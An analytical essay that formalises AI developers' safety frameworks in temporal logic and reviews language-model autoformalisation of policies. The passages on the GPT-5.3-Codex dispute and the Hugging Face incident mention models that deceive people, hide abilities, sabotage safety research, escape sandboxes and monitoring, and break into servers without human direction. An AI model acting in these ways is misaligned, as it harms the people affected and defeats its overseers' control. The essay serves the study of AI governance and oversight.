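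The formula contains no date, but a developer can still break it on a particular day, which isn't possible with a promise to develop safeguards at some point. It also requires the safeguards to stay in place. If a developer releases a model with a filter and switches the filter off three months later, the formula becomes false, because the model is still over the threshold and still on the market. The English sentence "we won't deploy it until safeguards are in place" fits both this formula and one written with FRET's "upon", which would have ended the duty as soon as the filter was first in place.

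If a model never drops back below a threshold, the formula is equivalent to a simpler one:

G (crossed ∧ deployed → safeguarded)

The translator also has to define *deployed*. A company's own staff may use a model for months before its release, and the formula restricts this only if *deployed* includes internal use.

### Three kinds of evidence

*Crossed* describes the model itself, but a developer can learn about it only through tests. Some commitments therefore depend on what the developer has concluded. Let *found* mean that the developer has concluded that the model is over the threshold, and *ruled_out* that it has concluded that the model is below it. While results are inconclusive, or before anyone has run the tests, neither is true. The commitment then has three versions:

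G (found ∧ deployed → safeguarded)

G (crossed ∧ deployed → safeguarded)

G (¬ruled_out ∧ deployed → safeguarded)

Suppose a model is on the market for six weeks, and regular updates make it more capable:

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model has crossed the threshold | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Developer has ruled this out | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
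| Developer has found that it crossed | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Safeguards in place | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

With *found*, the developer is in breach only in week 5. It is in breach from week 3 to week 5 with *crossed*, and from week 2 to week 5 with "cannot be ruled out". If the developer's conclusions are always correct, *found* entails *crossed*, and *crossed* entails ¬*ruled_out*, so each formula refines the one above it. If its tests can be wrong, this order may not hold. After a false alarm, for example, the *found* version restricts a harmless model and the *crossed* version doesn't.

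If the duty begins when a developer has *found* that a model reaches the threshold, an auditor can check this against the company's records. But the developer can avoid the duty by not testing the model, so the commitment needs a second duty to run the tests by a certain time. If the duty instead begins when reaching the threshold "cannot be ruled out", it applies even when the evidence is uncertain. The developer must then decide what evidence would rule the threshold out, and if it requires near-certainty, the duty will cover almost every new model.

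OpenAI's framework applies to models that "reach" a threshold, which seems to mean *crossed*. In practice, the company has sometimes acted on weaker evidence. In the system card for its coding model *GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI treats the model as High in cybersecurity but acknowledges that it has no definitive evidence that the model reaches that level.

The choice matters more at OpenAI's higher level, "Critical", where the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model might have reached this level in cybersecurity, and that it was pausing internal work on the model until stricter security controls were in place. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, concluded that Astra did meet the threshold.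 The duty to halt therefore began on 1 September under the *found* version, but in early August under "cannot be ruled out". From that earlier date, it covered all further development unless OpenAI had already specified the safeguards. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that "a significant number" of Astra workloads were paused in mid-August, which suggests that others continued.

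### Anthropic's policy since 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The old one committed the company to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry-wide recommendations have the familiar if-then form: if a model crosses a threshold, its developer should make a "strong argument" that the risk is under control. But Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its own plans are more modest:

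| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|
| A model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as its current ones |
| A model can replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on the most worrying routes to a weapon |
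| AI systems could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on the systems' capabilities and behaviour, on monitoring and on the level of risk |
| AI systems can automate or dramatically accelerate research in key fields | Run ambitious security projects, log and analyse all critical AI development, test alignment and safeguards, and publish the results with outside review |

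Some of these plans do not mention withholding a model. The first compares protections over time, and we could write it as G (protection ≥ baseline). Checking it would require a scale for comparing two sets of protections, because Anthropic allows the individual measures to change.

The thresholds themselves rest on different kinds of evidence. The one for sabotage covers systems that could "plausibly" do it, which is close to "cannot be ruled out". The one for automated research applies if Anthropic determines that its models have crossed it, which corresponds to *found*. For now, Anthropic assesses only AI research, and a model that crosses this threshold counts as "highly capable". The definition is roughly:

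highly_capable ↔ substitute ∨ (rate ≥ 2·expected ∧ rate ≥ 2·fastest ∧ attributable ∧ accelerating)

*Substitute* means that models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. The other route requires AI capabilities to progress at least twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and at least twice as fast as the fastest progress it has seen without such help over three or more model generations. It must also be plausible that automation is largely responsible (*attributable*), and continued progress must seem likely to bring further acceleration (*accelerating*).

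Anthropic defines "double" the rate as achieving in one year what developers would normally achieve in two. If effective computing power normally increases ninefold in a year, double the rate means an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Deciding what counts as *attributable* or *accelerating* still requires judgement.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy listed the controls that each level of capability would require. Anthropic found these lists too rigid for future models, so it now asks for strong arguments instead. It concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. In a formula, *strong argument* has to be a judgement predicate. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer still decide whether the company's own assessments are adequate.

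### Commitments that depend on competitors

The promises to delay a model are now in an appendix on competitors. Let *capable* mean that Anthropic has a highly capable model or is about to have one, and *proceed* that it continues to develop or deploy it. The appendix contains two conditional duties to delay:

G (capable ∧ alone → (¬proceed W (contained ∨ ¬lead)))

G (capable ∧ rivals_safe → (¬proceed W matched))

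*Alone* means that Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In that case, it will delay until it either has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained (*contained*) or no longer believes it has a significant lead (¬*lead*). *Rivals_safe* means that Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make the same kind of strong argument. In that case, it will delay until its own measures reduce risk at least as much as theirs (*matched*). The formulas are slightly too strict, because Anthropic promises to delay only "as needed".

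Together they cover only some of the possible situations:

| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | Duty to delay a highly capable model |
|---|---|
| None will soon have such a model | Until it has a strong argument or loses its lead |
| Some have one or soon will, and all of them can show that risk is contained | Until it matches their measures |
| Some have one or soon will, and at least one of them cannot show this | None |
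| The evidence is unclear | None |

Anthropic has no duty to delay a model, however dangerous, if even one careless competitor has a highly capable model. Anthropic argues that if only careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace of AI development. It adds that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other situations, but no trace can violate a promise to consider something.

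The bottom row depends on how Anthropic phrased its triggers. Both require positive evidence, so the duty to delay doesn't apply when Anthropic lacks that evidence. Anthropic could have reversed the default by promising to delay unless it had clear evidence that a competitor would soon have such a model. In the top row, the duty can end without anyone making the model safer, because a longer delay gives competitors more time to catch up.

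If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the policy requires both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, to approve the risk report. An outsider could verify these approvals from minutes. Many of the other firm clauses are also about procedure. For instance, Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months and share the unredacted version with at least 200 employees.

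### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks

OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. At the High level, the main duty has the basic form, with safeguards before deployment. At the Critical level, the table of thresholds contains a stricter rule:

G (critical → (halted W specified))

Read alone, this allows OpenAI to resume development once it has written down what adequate safeguards would be, even if it hasn't built them. Another passage requires safeguards during the development of such a model, so a translator needs to combine the two. Free Press Journal reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, but the September announcement about Astra still links to the April 2025 version. OpenAI's *Safety* page shows no replacement among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance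 Framework* applies parts of the company's approach to its regulatory duties, so anyone assessing legal compliance has to read both frameworks.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". Zhu compared versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its framework and found that several clauses had become less definite. Version 3.0 replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function". It also changed a safety case that "will be updated through red-teaming", meaning simulated attacks, to one that "may be updated if deemed necessary", and it lets the company consider competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy its own. In version 3.1, from 2026, more of the traced changes strengthened commitments than weakened them.

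These are some of the predicates in each framework:

| Framework | Defined, at least in part | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | *Highly capable* (a factor of 5 in cost, double the rate of progress), reporting intervals | *Strong argument*, *clear evidence*, *soon*, *significant lead*, *catastrophic risk is contained* |
| OpenAI, version 2 | *Severe harm*, the baselines of 2021 and 2024, a generation of progress in a fifth of the time | *Meaningful* assistance, *reasonably hardened* targets, *sufficiently minimise*, *large-scale* internal deployment |
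| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | No number in the clauses that Zhu quotes | *Substantially accelerating*, *historical rates*, *appropriate* governance, *if deemed necessary* |

Most of the numbers in Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks are in the conditions that trigger a duty. An outsider may therefore be able to tell roughly when a duty begins but have no test for whether the developer has fulfilled it.

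### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, claimed that the release violated SB 53 because it lacked safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. According to Fortune's *OpenAI violated California's AI safety law* (2026), the claim concerned safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, hiding its abilities or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but also called the wording "ambiguous".

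In the relevant row of the framework, the safeguards column requires measures against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. The risks column describes a danger that arises "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. A model with both abilities might escape the sandboxes and monitoring that OpenAI relies on to control every other risk.

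Let *cyber* mean that the model is High in cybersecurity, *auto* that it has long-range autonomy, *internal* that OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale, and *guarded* that the safeguards against misalignment are in place. The Midas Project's reading is

G (cyber ∧ internal → guarded)

and OpenAI's is

G (cyber ∧ auto ∧ internal → guarded)

Four predicates have 16 possible combinations of true and false, and the two formulas differ on only one. In that combination, the model is High in cybersecurity, OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale, the safeguards are missing, and the model lacks long-range autonomy. The Midas Project's formula forbids this combination, while OpenAI's permits it.

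OpenAI's reading fits the clause's purpose. The row lists two dangers: more frequent cyberattacks by criminals, which misuse safeguards address, and models that escape control, which misalignment safeguards address. If a model can't act alone for long, it is less clear what the misalignment safeguards would protect against. Fuller argued from a rule's purpose in the same way about the truck in the park.

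The wording supports the Midas Project's reading. OpenAI lists its duties in the safeguards column, and a drafter who wanted a second condition could have put it there. The framework also has a separate table for long-range autonomy, which proposes requiring a report on misalignment safeguards for a model with a High capability in any tracked category, so autonomy already had its own clause. One early commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, remarked in passing that cyber was the only category to trigger one set of safeguards. OpenAI published its clarification in the system card for the model in dispute, so outsiders could not have learned of it beforehand.

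OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, without proof. If it had applied the same caution to autonomy, *auto* would have meant "long-range autonomy cannot be ruled out", and the two readings would differ only for models that OpenAI had shown to lack long-range autonomy. This may be hard to show, because long-range autonomy is among the framework's "research categories", which include capabilities that OpenAI can't yet measure rigorously.

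Choosing a formula would not settle whether OpenAI broke its promise. The Midas Project objected to a public release, but the clause is about large-scale internal deployment, and outsiders don't know how widely OpenAI's staff used the model. OpenAI did have safeguards against misuse, which the same column lists as a separate duty. Its *Cyber Safety* page describes training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and using monitors to redirect high-risk traffic to a less capable model.

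Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026) reported that in July experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the misalignment safeguards. The disagreement about wording mattered less after that month's attack on Hugging Face, because agents that break into another company's servers without human direction seem to meet OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy. If they do, and OpenAI was using the models internally on a large scale, both formulas required the safeguards.

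### Why companies' thresholds are hard to compare

To show that one company's threshold is stricter than another's, we must prove that every model that crosses the laxer one also crosses the stricter one. This is rarely possible, because the thresholds refer to different people, harms and baselines. OpenAI's High level for biology and Anthropic's threshold for ordinary chemical and biological weapons both concern people with basic technical training. OpenAI's requires only that they can create a known threat, while Anthropic's also requires that they can use it and that the weapon has serious potential for catastrophic damage. A model that helped a graduate make a known poison that could kill a dozen people might cross OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's. On the other hand, OpenAI measures assistance against the tools of 2021, and Anthropic gives no baseline for this threshold.

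The thresholds for AI research contain numbers but are still hard to compare, because the companies measure speed against different baselines. One of OpenAI's tests for the Critical level is a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, or five times the speed. Anthropic's threshold is double the speed, measured against two other baselines, one of which is the fastest earlier rate. Suppose AI now progresses three times as fast as in 2024. If both of Anthropic's baselines equal the 2024 rate, this meets Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's. If the fastest earlier rate was twice the 2024 rate, it meets neither. Elsewhere in their definitions, both companies compare models with their own researchers, so a model could cross a threshold at a firm with junior staff but not at one with senior staff.

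OpenAI and Anthropic would have different duties even if their thresholds were identical. When a model fully automates AI research, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards, whereas Anthropic's duty to delay depends on what its competitors are doing.

### Common thresholds and risk models

Both companies have called for common rules. Anthropic would like third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. OpenAI's *AI policy window* asks governments for common measurements and "shared safety bars" for slowing or stopping development.

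OpenAI made a more specific proposal on 30 November 2026, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026). Developers would first have to show that they can monitor their systems well enough and then, before crossing each successive capability threshold, that they have adequate safeguards. OpenAI suggests combining other tests with perplexity, which it considers the closest available approximation to a model's "IQ".

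Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a text consists of N pieces and the model gives the actual pieces the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N)

A model that gives every correct piece of text a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1. Developers could define a common threshold as *crossed* ↔ perplexity ≤ p on an agreed text. The formula is clear, but perplexity depends on how a company divides text into pieces and on whether its model saw the test text in training, so developers would have to agree on both. Perplexity also doesn't measure whether a model can help somebody make a weapon. OpenAI acknowledges that a measure of intelligence can't guarantee control.

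An alternative is to start from the risk that society is willing to accept and work back to a threshold. Zhu cites earlier calls for frameworks that are more specific and closer to established risk management. Here is a simple model with invented numbers. Suppose n groups a year try to make a biological weapon, each with a chance q of success without AI. A dangerous model multiplies that chance by k, but safeguards ensure that only a share c of the groups can get its help. The expected number of successful attacks per year is

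n q (1 − c + c k)

Suppose 20 groups each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying out an attack in a given year without AI, which gives 0.002 expected attacks a year, and regulators would accept at most 0.004. If every group can use the model (c = 1), k can be at most 2, so the threshold is a model that doubles a group's chances. If safeguards stop nine in ten groups from using the model (c = 0.1), k can be as high as 11.

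The calculation measures capability and safeguards in common units, so two companies could compare their thresholds and see how much each safeguard reduces the risk. Its weak point is that nobody knows n or q well. If there are 200 groups instead of 20, the risk exceeds the limit before anyone uses a model. Regulators would also have to divide the limit among developers, since several companies could each stay within it but exceed it together.

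### When a new version is stronger or weaker

Refinement also gives us a way to compare two versions of one framework. Let O be the old version and N the new one, both written as formulas about what the developer may do:

- N strengthens O if N ⊢ O but O does not entail N.
- N weakens O if O ⊢ N but N does not entail O.
- N and O are incomparable if neither entails the other.

If the old version of a commitment, O, and the new version, N, each entail the other, only the wording has changed. A program can check for changes in substance by searching for a trace that satisfies N ∧ ¬O, which is conduct the revision newly permits, and for one that satisfies O ∧ ¬N, which is conduct it newly forbids.

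Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from April, compared the rate of AI progress only with the rate expected without AI's help. Version 3.4 adds a comparison with the fastest earlier rate. It also requires that further acceleration seem likely, while version 3.1 required only that it be possible. The more detailed definition weakens the policy because fewer models now count as highly capable, so the duties attached to that label apply less often.

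Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the pace of AI progress, but AI tools restored it. This would meet the threshold in version 3.1, because progress is twice as fast as it would have been without the tools, but not the one in version 3.4, because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic discusses this kind of case in its changelog and explains that it wants the threshold to capture runaway self-improvement. If that is the aim, version 3.4 may express it better. A weaker commitment isn't necessarily worse, and deciding whether it is requires validation.

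Version 3.4's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons requires a more capable model than version 3.1's but a less damaging weapon, so neither threshold implies the other. Version 3.1 covered models that significantly help a team to make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Version 3.4 covers models that can replace a world-leading specialist, for weapons about as damaging as COVID-19 or worse. A model that significantly helps a team to make a far more damaging weapon but can't replace the specialist crosses only the old threshold, and one that can replace the specialist only for a weapon about as damaging as COVID-19 crosses only the new one.

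Whole documents are nearly always incomparable, meaning that neither entails the other. Version 3.4 weakened one duty, since Anthropic must now share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff, and strengthened another, since Anthropic must now disclose when it redacts the public version. One change in each direction is enough to make two versions incomparable, so comparing commitments one by one is more informative.

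Vague wording limits the method. In version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, a threshold referred to AI research "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates", which version 3.0 changed to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". A smaller acceleration might now meet the threshold if "historical" includes the slower years before 2020, but a larger one might be necessary if it includes the faster years after 2024. Neither version entails the other until somebody defines the terms. Because the developer chooses the reading in practice, an outsider has good reason to treat the change as a weakening.

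### Silent revision

Zhu compared 710 commitments across twelve pairs of versions one by one, by judgement rather than by proof. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, trigger, actor, strength, disclosure or consequence. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened or removed a commitment or moved it to another document or a non-binding section. The codebook classes a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in some respects and weaker in others, but under the definition above it would be incomparable. Excluding the 54 changes flagged as mixed in this way lowers the share to 177 of 252, or 70%.

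OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promises "stronger requirements" for minimising risk, but Zhu classed 30 of the 32 material changes to existing commitments in that revision as weakenings, removals or relocations. The figure was 56 of 60 for Anthropic's revision of February 2026, but only 6 of 16 for the move from version 3.0 to 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework. These figures exclude 173 new commitments, so they don't show that the frameworks as a whole require less.

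Silent changes are those that the developer's own account doesn't identify. Zhu's figures for them cover only eight of the twelve pairs, because xAI published no account of its four revisions. The strict count of 64% includes changes that the developer announced only in part (34%), and the lenient count of 30% excludes them. A company might partially announce a change by reporting that it had changed its procedures without identifying which ones became weaker.

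On the strict count, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient count, the difference nearly disappears (33% and 30%), so companies seem to mention both kinds of change about equally often but describe the weakenings less clearly. Zhu doesn't infer that anyone meant to conceal the weakenings. Changelog writers may be keener to describe new measures. SB 53's duty to justify material changes had no visible effect. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% for the five after it, but eight revisions are too few to show much either way.

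These numbers are only as reliable as the coding, which language models largely did. A Claude model first coded all 710 commitments. Zhu then ruled on 244 individually and accepted the other 466 after checking a sample of 45. Zhu later re-examined 249 on which repeat runs had disagreed with the codes. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50. They agreed closely with Zhu's codes on which changes were material, but agreement on which changes the company had announced fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most of these disagreements were about whether an announcement was full or partial, so the strict 64% is less secure than the lenient 30%. No second person coded anything independently, and all the models came from Anthropic, whose policy supplied two of the twelve pairs.

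Zhu proposes that the law should require companies to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens a commitment. A redline, a copy of the text with all edits marked, would meet most of this requirement. For Anthropic's revision from version 3.0 to 3.1, the redline marked all five material changes, while the company's prose accounts left two unclear. However, a redline doesn't show which edits matter or whether they strengthen or weaken a commitment. If both versions existed as formulas, a developer could also publish an example of conduct that the new version permits and the old one forbade.

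A version label may not show that a file has been revised. Zhu found nine cases in which a company had replaced a file without changing its label, and two of the replacements materially altered the commitments. A translator should therefore keep a copy of the exact file they translated.

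## Translating policies into formal rules with language models

Two researchers took ten weeks to write the dressing robot's 146 requirements in FRET. A language model can draft that many formulas in an afternoon, and companies have begun to translate their policies this way, mainly to check what chatbots tell customers and to stop AI agents from taking forbidden actions. Computer scientists call machine translation of prose into formal statements autoformalisation. It removes most of the writing work, but someone still has to check that each formula means the same thing as the policy.

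### One clause through the pipeline

In an example from *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026), a musician shares her new album through a web app. Her policy includes the clause "Band members may download any track" and another that forbids downloads of tracks under embargo. The AutoCedar system translates such policies into Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services for rules about who may do what in a piece of software. Cedar allows a request if at least one "permit" rule allows it and no "forbid" rule applies, and refuses it otherwise.

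Most pipelines have four steps:

1. Split the document into single rules.
2. Have a language model propose a vocabulary of typed variables, meaning that each variable takes one kind of value, such as a number, a person or true/false.
3. Have the model write each rule as a formula in that vocabulary.
4. Check the result with other programs. A parser checks the grammar and types, and a solver looks for contradictions and for rules that can never apply. Any errors go back to the model, which tries again.

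For the clause about band members, the model might give every user a text field called *role* and permit a download when

principal.role == "band member"

where *principal* is Cedar's word for whoever makes the request. The grammar is correct, the types match, and the rule is consistent with the embargo. But it lets a member of any band download the album. The musician meant her own band:

resource.album.band.members.contains(principal)

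Here *resource* is the track. The condition looks up the track's album, then the album's band, and tests whether the person is a member. AutoCedar produced this version when Vatsa and colleagues ran it. They point out that no later check could have caught the other version, because all the later checks use the vocabulary from step 2.

Other systems use different languages. Amazon's service for checking chatbots uses SMT-LIB, the standard input language for SMT solvers, programs that work out whether a set of formulas can all be true together. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) includes a version that uses the proof assistant Lean. A language model writes a formal specification of the policy, then programs that check an AI agent's work, then proofs that each program agrees with the specification in every case. Lean checks the proofs, so a person has to read only the specification.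 However, every proof could still succeed if the specification contained the *role* mistake.

### Repeated translation

One safeguard is to translate a clause several times and compare the results. A solver tests whether the formulas are equivalent, so superficial differences don't count as disagreement.

Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026), in *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, generated ten translations of each text with a large model and grouped the equivalent ones. They measured disagreement by entropy:

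H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_k ln p_k)

where p₁ to p_k are the probabilities of the k groups. If we estimate these from the number of translations in each group, a split of nine to one gives an entropy of 0.33, and a split of four, three and three gives 1.09. When entropy was low, the researchers kept a translation from the largest group. At medium entropy, a language model chose between the two largest groups, and at high entropy they merged the top two translations or discarded the text. They then trained a much smaller model on the selected translations. Its first attempt was correct for 44% of test sentences, up from 16% before training, and at least one of ten attempts was correct for 55%. The test sentences came from FOLIO, a set of logic problems with reference translations, so the results may not carry over to company policies.

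Agreement between models is good evidence only if they make different mistakes. If three models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. But if one model interprets the phrase "band member" as a job title, the others may well do the same. *AUDAGENT* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) uses a vote among several language models to formalise AI agents' privacy policies, and this method also depends on the models' errors being independent.

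Agreement also has a cost, which An, Bayless and colleagues (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, measured for Amazon's service. The service translates a company's policy once, and the company's experts can correct the result. Three language models then translate each chatbot answer, and in the strictest setting the service approves an answer only if all three translations agree and the answer follows from the policy. On a benchmark called ConditionalQA-logic, the results were:

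| Method | Valid answers approved (of 1,131) | Other answers approved (of 558) |
|---|---|---|
| One translation | 317 | 27 |
| Three translations that all agree | 169 | 10 |
| One language model as judge, without logic | 400 | 35 |

Amazon's researchers report a "soundness" of 99.4% for the strictest setting, because the service wrongly approved 10 of all 1,689 answers. A service that approved nothing would score 100% on this measure. Of the 179 answers the service approved, 5.6% were wrong, and it approved only 15% of the valid answers. This setting may suit a bank that would rather send most questions to its staff than give a customer a wrong answer. But all three translations use the same formal policy, so agreement between them would not reveal an error in that policy.

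### Translating back into English

Another check is to translate the formula back into English, translate that English into a second formula, and test whether the two formulas are equivalent. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, tried this on real laws, using 150 traffic rules and 77 hunting and fishing rules from Texas. With Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, the two formulas were equivalent for 45% to 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law.

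When the formulas differed, a language model diagnosed which of the three translations had lost the meaning and redid it, for up to three rounds. This raised the share of matches to between 79% and 86%. GPT-5.2 identified the first translation as the faulty one almost every time, partly because it was instructed to examine that one first. When Claude diagnosed GPT's translations instead, the share rose to 91% for traffic and 95% for wildlife.

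These gains don't show that the first formula, the one a user would keep, got better, because repairing the second or third translation leaves it unchanged. When Claude handled the traffic rules, only a quarter of its diagnoses pointed to the first translation, so most of the repairs helped a rule pass the check without changing the first formula. This is harmless if that formula was already right.

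One of the researchers compared 25 of Claude's formulas with the law without knowing which had passed. Of the 14 that passed, 13 were faithful, but so were 8 of the 11 that failed. If passing had nothing to do with faithfulness, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in five. The researchers also used a small language model to compare each rule with its back-translation. Among rules that passed, it classified about 16% of the pairs as unrelated or contradictory, compared with 29% among rules that failed. This comparison covers many more rules, but the model wasn't trained on legal text, and the researchers call its results noisy.

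Exceptions, such as a condition that suspends a duty, caused some of the most persistent failures. The back-translation turned these exceptions into positive statements, so the second formula meant the opposite of the first.

A round trip misses any error that appears in both formulas. If the first formula for "drivers must stop and give way" omits giving way, the back-translation will too, and the second formula will match the first. Comparing the back-translation with the original sentence could reveal this omission, but probably not the *role* mistake, because "Users who are band members may download any track" sounds just like the original clause. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026), which deals with statements about computer code, also cautions that round trips are not always reliable. Its own method compares the two versions clause by clause in both directions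 and takes the surrounding code into account.

### Test cases

A single test case would expose the *role* mistake if a drummer from another band asked for a track and the app were expected to refuse, but somebody has to think of that test.

Amazon's service can use a solver to generate test cases. The solver explores the situations that the formal policy distinguishes and works out the verdict in each, and a person then decides whether the verdict is right. This finds combinations of conditions that people overlook, but only those that the policy's vocabulary can express. For example, if the vocabulary includes roles but not bands, the solver can't produce a case about two different bands.

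Tests written by the same language model that wrote the rules are weaker still, because one misreading can affect both. *SCOPE* (2026) makes this objection to programs checked against self-generated tests, describing such programs as fitted to "a proxy for the policy". SCOPE's own method uses a stronger model to apply the full policy to difficult cases and label them. The stronger model may read the policy better, but its reading is also a proxy for the policy.

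In *PolicyGuard*, Malik, Singh and Azad (2026) describe a system built at Fujitsu that checks contracts against a company's negotiation guidelines. One rule flags a contract that allows more than ten days to confirm an oral disclosure in writing. To test each rule, they rewrote a compliant passage to break it, checked the label by hand, and ran the system to see whether it flagged the violation. This test can find rules that never flag anything, but not rules that flag too often.

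Malik and colleagues tested PolicyGuard on 95 guidelines from a real company and five confidentiality agreements. The company's legal team verified the 475 reference answers. PolicyGuard was right in 93.4% of cases, compared with 75.8% when the same model, GPT-4.1, read the guideline and the contract and decided directly. Accuracy is a poor guide here, because a system that called everything compliant would have scored 86.5%. Elsewhere, the paper puts the compliant share at roughly 70%, which doesn't fit that baseline. PolicyGuard's F1 score for finding breaches, a more informative measure, was 74, while none of the four prompting methods scored above 43. PolicyGuard also gave the same verdict in all ten repeated runs for 97% of cases. These are good results on a realistic task, though they come from the system's developers and cover only one company.

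### Human review

A person who sees the two versions of the band rule side by side will pick the right one, but few people would notice the mistake in a long file of code, so it matters how rules are shown to reviewers. Amazon's service shows non-experts each rule in structured English built from fixed templates, because a language model might describe the rule it was supposed to write instead of the one it wrote. Bhat and colleagues limit what the reviewer has to read to the Lean specification. That is still a formal text, and the studies of temporal logic suggest that even experts overestimate how well they read formulas.

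AutoCedar has the reviewer approve small pieces in sequence. The reviewer first approves the vocabulary, one type, attribute or action at a time, and so would see a *role* field before any rule used it. The reviewer then approves a map of which sentences apply to which actions, and finally each condition, shown in plain English beside its source sentence. In 200 cases with reference policies, AutoCedar's policy was equivalent to the reference in 178, compared with 132 when the same language model wrote the policy directly. Vatsa and colleagues also tested 316 access requests based on requirements from healthcare, education and conference management. AutoCedar decided 268 correctly, while direct generation decided 109 correctly.

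A language model can replace the human reviewer, as in the album example. But the reviewing model may share the first model's misreading, which is also the weakness of relying on agreement between translations.

### Completed tasks and blocked actions

Some studies measure how useful the rules are without measuring whether they match the policy. Bhat and colleagues tested their system on τ²-bench, a benchmark that includes a telecom company's rulebook for customer-service agents. Their programs checked an agent's work in progress and reported breaches to the agent. The share of telecom tasks that the Qwen3-30B model completed rose from 32% to 87%. However, the benchmark's accuracy score doesn't cover some of the rulebook's duties, such as the checks an agent must make before changing a customer's data plan. The system could mistranslate that rule without affecting the score.

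*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026), from the company Sondera, uses a constructed policy of 88 rules for agents that handle medical records. A language model had drafted the policy for an earlier study, whose researchers wrote safeguards by hand for 23 of the rules. In the new pipeline, one model writes rules in Cedar, Cedar's tools check them for errors and conflicts, and other models judge whether they match the original policy. The team then replayed recordings of agents at work and counted how many recordings the Cedar rules would have blocked.

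On ordinary tasks with the agents' default tools, the rules blocked all 89 runs in which an agent tried to change a record. Mondl and colleagues present this as a sign that their rules cover more of the policy than the handwritten safeguards did, but rules that forbade every change would also have blocked all 89. Two of the rules that fired most often require an agent to restate the patient's details and get confirmation before changing a record. The block rate doesn't show whether the agents broke these rules every time or the translation is too strict. Mondl and colleagues warn that overly strict rules lead developers to switch the protection off. Finding out whether these rules are too strict would require comparing a sample of the blocked actions with the English policy.

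### Soft rules

Bhat and colleagues give "respond as soon as possible" as an example of a soft rule that programs struggle to check. A language model asked to formalise it can write F responded, which sets no deadline, invent a deadline, as in F≤24h responded, or leave the rule out. None of these options is faithful to the rule. If the model leaves it out, the specification will still look complete to anyone who doesn't compare it with the source.

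PolicyGuard and SCOPE keep such judgements out of the formula. PolicyGuard turns each condition into a true/false question, a language model answers it from the contract and cites the relevant passage, and a solver combines the answers. SCOPE similarly uses small language models for conditions that need interpretation and ordinary code for exact calculations. The conditions left to a language model are in effect judgement predicates that the model decides. A reader can at least see where the judgement occurs and dispute one answer without rejecting the whole verdict.

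A yes/no question still forces a definite answer in every borderline case. The programs in *interwhen* can also return "unknown", but that answer is for cases where the agent's record doesn't yet contain the necessary facts. Two people may have all the facts and still disagree about whether four hours was "as soon as possible".

### Clauses with several readings

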